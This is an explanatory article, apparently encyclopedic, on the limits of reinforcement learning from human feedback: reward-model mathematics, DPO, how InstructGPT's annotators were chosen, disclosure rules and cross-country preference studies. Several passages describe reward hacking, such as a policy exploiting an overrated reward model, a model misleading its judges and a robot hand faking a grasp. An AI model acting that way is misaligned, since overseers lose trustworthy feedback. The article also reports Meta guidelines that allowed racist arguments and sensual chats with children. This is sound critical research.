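# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: whose preferences it records, how it combines them, and how late it corrects them

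## How does RLHF turn people's judgements into a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains artificial intelligence systems towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. In the usual version for language models, people read two answers that a model has given to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices so that it can score any new answer. Developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well. OpenAI credited the method when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own assistants.

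Three features of RLHF have drawn criticism. The people who supply the judgements work alone, and developers rarely publish those judgements. Training pools the judgements into a single fixed score, although people disagree with one another and change their minds. The finished model reaches users worldwide before anyone can observe some of its effects on society. How serious these limits are depends on how one person's judgement comes to shape the answer another person reads.

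### Origins

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF back to revealed preference theory, the idea from economics that an observer can infer someone's goals from their choices. In an early machine-learning system called TAMER, people scored a software agent's actions as it went along, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) dates the modern form of the method to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent at work, many of them from Atari games, and trained the agent to do what a model of those choices predicted people would prefer.

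Researchers began applying RLHF to language models in 2019, first for narrow tasks such as summarization. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and described the training method that most later work copied. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

The paper by Casper and colleagues was the first broad survey of what can go wrong with RLHF. It groups problems by the stage at which they arise: collecting feedback from people, training the model that scores answers, or tuning the language model. Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require a different method. They class careless mistakes by tired workers as tractable, along with the difficulty of finding a representative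 group of judges. They class a model's ability to win approval by misleading its judges as fundamental, because the training rewards approval and has no separate measure of what is good. They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp, but where it is drawn matters to anyone who hopes to fix RLHF by choosing better judges.

### From text prediction to comparisons

Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same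 base model, answered in two sentences.

The first step towards the second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. This gives it the format of an assistant, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the limits of this approach. Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity often have no single correct answer to imitate. Most people also find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal one.

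The next step is to collect comparisons. An annotator, usually a paid worker with written instructions, sees a prompt and two answers and marks one as better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but a reader of the record can't tell whether that was because of the correct name, the caveat or the fuller reply.

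Some developers have asked people to rank several answers, or to give marks from 1 to 5 as well as a ranking. But Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers often reduce such data to pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. These pairs don't record whether a preference was narrow or overwhelming.

### The reward model

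The third step turns a pile of comparisons into a score for any answer whatever. Developers take a copy of the language model, usually the fine-tuned one, and replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number. This is the reward model. Its training rests on an assumption about how choices relate to scores, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model after a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

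Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B for a given prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, their difference is 0 and P is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, P is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A 2-point lead gives 88%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%.

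To fit the scores, developers adjust the reward model so as to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss for a comparison is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the rejected answer leads by 1. Liu and colleagues note that if the part of the network that produces the answers' features stays fixed, training the reward model amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, on the difference between the two answers' lists of features (4,096 features for the small model LLaMA 7B).

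The formula uses only the difference between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and nobody can tell from it whether an answer is good or merely better than a bad alternative.

The other consequence is that the reward model cannot distinguish a divided population from one hesitant person. Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose A. The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The best-fitting gap would be the same if a single annotator compared the pair 100 times and chose A 73 times. Reward models also don't reproduce individual choices very closely. Lambert and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models in the published literature agreed with human choices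 in roughly 60 to 75% of cases.

### Tuning against the score

In the last step, developers train the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy at this stage because they treat it as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer at once, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much any one update can change the policy.

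If developers pursued the score alone, the policy would soon find answers that the reward model overrates. The scores are only an estimate from limited data, and they are least reliable for text unlike anything the annotators saw. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. What it maximises is

expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's answers over a large set of prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average, over answers the policy actually gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for each answer and the starting model's. For an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did, that logarithm is log 10, about 2.3. The weight λ scales the penalty, so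 at λ = 0.1 that answer would need an extra 0.23 of score to offset it.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, A scored 1 higher than the other answer. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the tuned policy gives A 73% of the time at λ = 1, which matches the annotators' split, and 88% of the time at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 it gives the other answer only about once in 22,000 attempts, even though 27 annotators in 100 preferred it. Real training runs do not reach this optimum, so these figures are not forecasts for any product. They do show that how often users see the majority's preferred answer depends on λ, which the developer sets, as well as on the size of the majority.

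### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO takes the exact solution just described, in which the best policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/λ), and solves it for the score r. Up to a constant for each prompt, r equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and Bradley–Terry needs only these differences. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for r in the loss above and train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Lambert recounts that the method had little visible effect for some months, until developers found that it needed a lower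 learning rate (smaller steps in training). It then spread quickly among groups that publish their models. DPO takes less computation and has fewer components than training with a separate reward model. But the policy still contains an implicit score, based on the same comparisons, formula for choice and penalty, so any faults in the assumptions behind a reward model also apply to DPO.

### What the method takes for granted

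Lambert and colleagues tried to list those assumptions and found ten. Some have support in economic or mathematical theory, and others are what they call presumptions, practices that the field adopted without much argument. The most basic is that human preferences exist at all. The steps above depend mostly on four claims, which partly overlap with their list.

- Each annotator has a preference. A form with two answers on it will collect a choice from someone who has no view on the matter as readily as from someone who does. The obvious check is to ask again, or to ask slightly differently, and it belongs to the question of how stable the preferences that RLHF records are.
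- The task captures that preference. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained by watching flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it looked like a successful grasp. With text, much depends on the instructions and on what the annotator has time to verify, which is part of asking whose judgements developers collect and who can inspect them. Stability bears on this claim as well, since a choice that changes with the wording of the task is partly a product of the task.
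- Disagreement is noise around one shared score. In the formal outline that Casper and colleagues give, before they criticise it, the feedback comes from a human with a single reward function, plus random error. How much preferences differ between populations tests whether that picture is roughly true. What a single reward model does with disagreement tests how much harm follows if it is false, and there researchers have borrowed from the theory of voting.
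- The score holds for later users and later dates. Neither the loss nor the objective contains a term for who made a judgement, or when. Lambert and colleagues list among the presumptions that shifts in preference over time and between contexts do not undermine the reward model as a target. Evidence on stability tests the claim for individuals, and the harms that appear only after release test it for whole societies.

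Few people who work with RLHF would claim that all four assumptions are literally true. Lambert defends Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation that often works well, and Liu and colleagues, who describe human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", treat the mismatch as a list of problems for statisticians to solve. This position seems fair for a great many requests. Most annotators, for example, will prefer an answer that names the correct president of South Africa to one that names the wrong person, whoever they are and whenever they answer. The assumptions are less accurate for requests where reasonable people want different things, but training uses the same loss for those requests.

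### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF no longer dominates post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the newer technique, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests, so no one has to express a preference. Tülu 3, from 2024, used both preferences and verifiable rewards. Training on about a million preference pairs made the model much better at conversation and also improved its other skills. A short run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers then improved abilities such as mathematics. Developers have since devoted a growing share of the computing power to verifiable rewards. But a program cannot check the right way to reply to someone who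 is panicking about a presentation, so tone, format, warmth and the handling of delicate requests remain matters of preference.

People need not make every comparison. In AI feedback, a language model compares or grades the answers, often against written criteria. One reason to use it is cost. Lambert puts the budget for human preference data at between $100,000 and $1 million, more than many open projects could pay. Some developers also write a model specification, a public statement of how their model should behave, and train the model to follow it. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and in its Constitutional AI method a model judges some answers against written principles.

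The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further than most in its published work. The final training stage of its R1 model (2025) still used reward models for general preferences alongside checkable problems. For the successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system without conventional reward models. Simple rules and test cases handle tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the language model itself uses a rubric to reason about and judge each answer, and it trains as a judge and as a writer at the same time. DeepSeek claims better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no number with the claim. Such a system still relies on human judgement, since people supply those annotations and somebody has to decide what a good rubric contains. Far fewer people may be involved, but changing the judge does not by itself remove the assumption of a shared score,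 because the judge's verdict still serves as a single target for a model that everyone will use.

American developers disclose less about the balance. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text, a phrase that could cover choices by people, by models or by both. An unofficial Chinese translation of the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 gives more detail about people's role. According to it, Anthropic recruits crowd workers to help improve its models by selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour, while post-training as a whole aims to produce an assistant that behaves in line with the constitution. The translation may not be reliable on exact wording, but it suggests that human comparisons are still part of the process.

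For now, only the developers of Claude and GPT-6 Astra are in a position to know how much of the signal that shapes these models still comes from human choices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists synthetic data and human-generated text together. The form requires only a broad range for the amount of text, and OpenAI selected more than 10 trillion tokens. A million comparisons at a thousand tokens each would be a ten-thousandth of that minimum, so even a very large programme of human feedback would not be visible in the figure. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment to changes that run from the pre-training data to "our grading during reinforcement learning", without specifying whether people or other models do the grading. Lambert, who has built such systems, writes that the developers of the most complex models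 have not released full details of their training.

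## Whose judgements are collected, and who can inspect them?

RLHF's preference data can be private in two senses. Annotators usually judge alone, without hearing why someone else would choose differently, and this affects what their judgements contain. Developers also tend to keep the resulting records to themselves, along with the annotators' instructions and most facts about who the annotators were, which limits what outsiders can check. A company could do one without the other. It could publish every choice made by people who never spoke to one another, or it could convene a panel to argue over hard cases and release nothing.

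OpenAI documented its annotators for InstructGPT unusually well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose them, who they were and how often they disagreed with one another.

### The people who trained InstructGPT

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. To screen candidates, they measured how often each one agreed with them about which prompts and answers contained sensitive content, such as toxic or political text, and about how answers ranked in quality. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. The rough cutoffs were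 75% agreement with the researchers and an average grade of 6, though the final choice was subjective. Applicants who often disagreed with OpenAI's staff about which answer was better therefore had little chance of being hired to provide the preferences the model would learn.

Nineteen of the annotators answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one person each, or about 5%. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and about nine in ten had a university degree. About half the team did not reply, so these figures describe the whole team only roughly.

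The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, most of which the annotators had written. They used about 33,000 for the reward model, roughly four in five of them from customers. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. If the 40 annotators had shared the work equally, each would have ranked the answers to about 830 prompts. The last stage of training used another 31,144 customer prompts but no new human judgements, because the reward model scored the answers. The researchers encouraged annotators to mark ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the ties before training, so the reward model had no data on where people were indifferent.

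Two annotators who saw the same answers agreed 72.6% of the time. One would expect this rate if every pair of answers divided people about 84 to 16 (0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73), although some pairs were surely close to unanimous and others close to even. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, 73%, so these annotators didn't disagree unusually often. But to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons, so for most of the data they could not tell a contested choice from an obvious one. They acknowledged the problem and added that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text mainly affects a minority.

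OpenAI had some evidence that InstructGPT had not just picked up the quirks of its 40 annotators. It hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. It also divided its annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on four of them and tested its predictions on the fifth. The model predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for annotators from the groups it had learned from. However, everyone in both tests came through Upwork or Scale AI, so the results are little evidence about people those suppliers don't reach, or about differences between whole populations.

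Customers influenced the model too, because they supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. More than 96% of the text was in English. The annotators saw a customer's prompt but not the setting in which the answer would appear, and had to infer what the customer wanted.

### What written instructions decide

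Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". An annotator following the instructions could therefore prefer one of two answers in training and the other in the evaluation. The researchers later described the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation, which is roughly what one would expect from the order used in training.

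The researchers also instructed labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, listed the relevant factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected that their instruction was partly to blame for such hedging, but they did not test this by training a second model without the instruction.

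Annotators could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, where the researchers answered them. They could therefore learn some of the reasons behind these rules, but only from the researchers, who paid them and had selected them for agreement.

A much longer set of instructions became public in August 2025 through Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), which reported on an internal Meta document that Reuters had obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' copy of the Reuters report, the standards allowed romantic or sensual conversation with children but prohibited describing children under 13 as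 sexually desirable. They prohibited hate speech, except that a chatbot could argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a disclaimer. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, it could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not one girl impaling another.

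According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the revised version. In a letter, US Senator Markey's office (2025) asked for a copy of the standards by late September.

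The standards described acceptable answers, not necessarily ideal ones. Reuters did not trace any of the rulings into preference data, so it is unclear how they affected Meta's models. But if contractors applied them when comparing answers, their choices recorded Meta's policy, whether or not they agreed with it, so the data should not be read as a survey of what people like. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found it understandable that Meta had kept the document confidential, but also frustrating, because such documents are among the best available descriptions of how a system should behave.

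### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal. Three indicators concern data that people create for training. Companies earn credit for disclosing its main sources, the instructions they gave for producing it, and the pay, location and labour protections of the workers.

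The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in reading the fall because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies since 2024. New entrants were only part of the reason, though, as Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, and some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish.

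Total scores are an imperfect guide to preference data, but Wan and colleagues found that training data in general was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 points each, share no information about the data behind their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. IBM scored 95. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also breaks down scores by business model. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, or because some companies have less to reveal. In the 2024 edition, several companies earned credit on human labour by stating that they used none.

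Recent disclosure law may not force Anthropic and OpenAI to say more clearly how far their 2026 models depend on human comparisons. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the types of label in any labelled dataset. A developer could comply by stating that its data includes preferences between pairs of answers, without revealing who gave them, what instructions those people followed or how much they disagreed.

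The European Union divides its requirements between two documents. One is a public summary of training content, whose official template does not require a description of annotators or their instructions. The other is a documentation form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This form covers the methods and resources a developer used to annotate its data, but it is mainly for regulators, who can request it. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they write there. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The comparison came only months after the code appeared, too early to judge its effect.

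### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a group of annotators is a good one depends on its purpose. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers have conflated three purposes. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to settle. They may give evidence about something other than the designers' opinions, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe or what a community believes. Or they may hold authority, in which case their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they are wrong.

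Designers who only want annotators to extend their own judgement can overrule them whenever they disagree. If annotators are giving evidence, it would be irrational to ignore what they say, though other evidence may outweigh it. Authority is harder for annotators to acquire, and Coyne doubts that one paid worker could have it. He suggests that a randomly chosen, representative group could act as a "mini-legislature", provided that the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that the developer still hires the group, writes the questions and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then do not interfere with them.

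Coyne finds all three roles in published research. A team at Anthropic treated annotators as a source of evidence in 2022, when it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year. The method models each annotator separately, so whoever runs the system can choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. This classification seems generous, because a jury can hardly bind the developer who picks its members.

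InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with themselves. But they began the same discussion by saying that the model was aligned to the annotators' preferences, and elsewhere they said they wanted people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Both statements are closer to the evidence role. Coyne notices a similar mixture in the screening test and argues that such mixtures are self-defeating, because removing people who disagree with the designers leaves a group that is worse at reporting what anyone else thinks.

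Coyne also suspects that annotators who are told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" will not know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own views. There is some evidence against this, since all 19 InstructGPT annotators who replied to a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But they had volunteered to answer their employer's survey, and they could have found the task clear without considering whose standard of harm to apply.

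### One harmfulness question, worked through

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to lose weight before a wedding, and it gives them a plan for a five-day water fast, with one line telling them to see a doctor. A developer asks 100 annotators whether the answer is harmful, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The table applies Coyne's scheme to this case and divides the evidence role by what the evidence is about.

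| Role | Who should judge | A suitable question | How to check the judgements | What the 60–40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who match the designers' rulings on test cases | Does this answer break company policy? | Compare them with answers marked by the designers | Some annotators have misread the policy |
| Evidence about facts | People who know about fasting and its risks | Given what you know, could this plan injure someone? | Measure agreement among annotators | The plan is probably harmful, if most annotators are reliable |
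| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Would people in your community find this harmful? | Check the sample; disagreement is no sign of error | Opinion is divided, and the 60% is itself the result |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? | Check that the selection was fair; disagreement is no sign of error | A majority has voted against the answer |

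When annotators are meant to apply the designers' own policy, a majority vote doesn't determine which judgement is correct. If the designers think the warning makes the plan acceptable, the 60 annotators who disagree are wrong, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions or replace some of the annotators.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that adding annotators can make a majority verdict on a question of fact more reliable. If each annotator is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 11 about 92%. Working alone helps keep their mistakes independent, because people who hear a confident colleague first may all make the same mistake. Coyne criticises Anthropic's 2022 project on similar grounds, because its staff discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel.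 But if each annotator is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because few of them know what fasting does to a person with diabetes, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

If the developer wants to know what a community thinks, reducing the 100 answers to "harmful" discards the 60/40 split. It also changes what the reward model learns. Suppose the 60 people who find the plan harmful prefer a refusal, and the other 40 prefer the plan. A reward model fitted to all 100 choices scores the refusal higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4. If the developer records only the majority's verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so that record doesn't limit the gap.

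If annotators' judgements are treated as votes, majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and the minority may have a reason to accept it if they can expect to win on other questions. But Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt the majority's decision binds a minority that loses every time, and weighting votes by group may then be fairer. Having annotators work alone also seems less attractive if they are voting, because they can't persuade one another. Members of a legislature normally hear one another's arguments before they vote, and proposals for public and continuing feedback try to add a similar exchange.

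### When an unrepresentative pool is a fault

Critics often object that annotators do not resemble the people who use the models, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded this about InstructGPT. Whether this is a defect depends on what the annotators were for. If they were there to extend the researchers' judgement, it did not matter that no annotator surveyed was over 65, so long as they could make the same decisions the researchers would have made. Coyne calls the demand for representation misplaced in that case. The complaint should be about the researchers, who had no public mandate to decide what a chatbot may say.

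When judgements are used as evidence about facts, the raters' knowledge matters more than how closely they represent the population. People who have had an eating disorder may recognise dangers in the fasting plan that others overlook, so a developer might want far more of them than a representative sample would contain. A pool without them could miss the harm, even if it matches the national census in age, sex and income.

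A skewed pool of annotators is a fault if the developer wants to learn what a community thinks, and hiring more people from the same source will only make the wrong answer look more precise. The skew does more damage when annotators are supposed to hold authority, because their only claim to it is that they were chosen fairly to represent everyone else.

If developers respond to criticism by recruiting annotators from more countries but still discard those who disagree with staff, the new recruits can add little beyond what staff already thought. Coyne warns that a developer could also advertise such a pool as independent while keeping control of the results, and so appear to have shared responsibility for harmful answers when it hasn't.

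Coyne proposes dividing the judgements among different groups. Designers could settle questions of tone, qualified people could check medical facts, and a sample of the community could judge what is offensive. A representative body with real authority would decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. This would cost more, and the separate results would still have to be combined when, say, the most accurate answer is also offensive. Coyne acknowledges that this problem remains unresolved. Someone has to choose how much each result counts, and whether that should be the designers, experts or representatives of the public is an open question.

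### The case for confidentiality

Developers have reasons to keep annotation records confidential, and annotators' privacy is probably the best of them. In the InstructGPT survey, seven countries had one respondent each. If OpenAI had released every ranking with the annotator's nationality attached, colleagues could have worked out how the Albanian or the Uruguayan judged sexual, violent and political material. Releasing the records could also expose customers' personal details, because the filters used to remove them from the training prompts can miss some.

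Publication could also help people game the system. Users who know exactly where the limits are can write requests that stay just inside them, and applicants for annotation work could memorise the designers' answers to the screening test. A competitor could also use published comparisons to train its own model without paying for them.

These reasons apply to some records much more than to others. They all count against releasing every comparison with details of the person who made it, but they give little support to hiding how many annotators there were, how the developer selected them or how often they disagreed. OpenAI published all of this for InstructGPT. Instructions fall in between. The fear of gaming gives developers some reason to withhold a rule about weapons, but very little reason to withhold a rule about whether to reward cautious answers. Developers can also retire screening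 questions and then publish them, as examination boards do with old papers. The argument from trade secrecy is hard to assess from outside, and Wan and colleagues list the real costs of transparency among the questions that research has yet to answer. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. Meta's standards suggest that developers also keep some rules secret because publishing them would be embarrassing.

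### Can a published specification take the place of the records?

If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, a published model specification gives outsiders much of what they need to inspect that judgement. It states how the model is meant to behave, so anyone can compare that with what the model does. It also makes clear who is responsible for the choices.

A company's working rules can differ from its public ones. By Meta's own account, the passages about children contradicted its policies, yet senior staff had approved the document containing them and contractors were supposed to follow it. Nobody reading only the policies could have known this. InstructGPT is a more innocent example. Ouyang and colleagues printed a long extract from the instructions for the final evaluation, where harmlessness and truthfulness usually outranked helpfulness. They explained that the order had been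 different in training, but someone who read only the extract would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned.

Rules also leave many cases open. InstructGPT's printed instructions told annotators to use their "best judgment" for difficult trade-offs. Pairs of annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of their comparisons, despite detailed instructions, training and direct contact with the researchers. A specification cannot show whether such disagreements are random, concentrated in medical questions, or mostly between annotators from one country and the rest.

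Replacing annotators with a model that applies the specification narrows this gap but does not close it. Coyne points out that the designers' preferences then enter through the principles they write, while the model interprets words such as "harmful" using what it learned from its training text. That interpretation might reflect careful moral reasoning, common opinion or a mixture of the two. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the model's verdicts to find out how it interprets the rules.

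A specification is least adequate when a developer claims to have consulted the public. A developer that claims to know what a community thinks has to show how it drew its sample and how opinions were distributed. One that claims representatives made the decision has to show what they decided and that training followed their decision. Developers could support either claim without releasing every record. They could publish their working instructions, rates of disagreement by subject and a selection of contested comparisons with personal details removed, and let an independent auditor examine the rest under a duty of confidentiality. Wan and colleagues already credit companies that allow a third party direct access to their training data.

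## How much do preferences differ between populations?

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT did not show whether people elsewhere would have wanted a different model. Researchers have since asked people in dozens of countries to judge chatbots' answers, and found differences between countries as well as wide disagreement within them. It is harder to tell how much of this variation comes from people's values, because two groups can give different ratings for other reasons, such as having asked the chatbots about different things.

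### Linking ratings to people

Most public collections of preference data contain little about the people who supplied it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect this information in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two about something that divided people in their community or country.

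Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100. Unlike OpenAI, the researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so each person applied their own standard. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which uses PRISM to adapt reward models to different cultures, reproduces part of one conversation. A participant from Mexico asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza. The participant gave 79 to a reply saying that Israel had never used nuclear weapons and that there was no evidence it planned to, and 60 to a refusal to discuss the matter.

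To compare groups, Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat the others. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A version of Meta's Llama fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. These are large shifts in a list of 21, but the rankings were unstable. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, chance alone made the order of the top ten uncertain. The rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

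No model was most people's favourite, even within one country. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if favourites were picked at random.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When all 100 were men, women and non-binary people tended to be less satisfied. When all 100 were white, non-white participants were worse off than when a representative 100 chose, even though average satisfaction across the American sample was higher.

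### People vary more than models do

PRISM's participants could only choose among the answers that models gave. Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that this hides many preferences. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every model offers secular comfort, annotators can compare thousands of replies without revealing that some people want a religious one.

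The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, in a local language, and chose among four answers to each. One answer came from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third balanced those values.

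Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. Traditional or survival answers scored 0, balanced answers 0.5, and secular or self-expression answers 1. Each person's position was the average score of the answers they chose. The main analysis excluded cases where people chose the Llama answer.

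In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression sides. They report that the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. This is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest score any model reached on each dimension. It describes people's general leanings, so the other 59% would not necessarily dislike the models' answers. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

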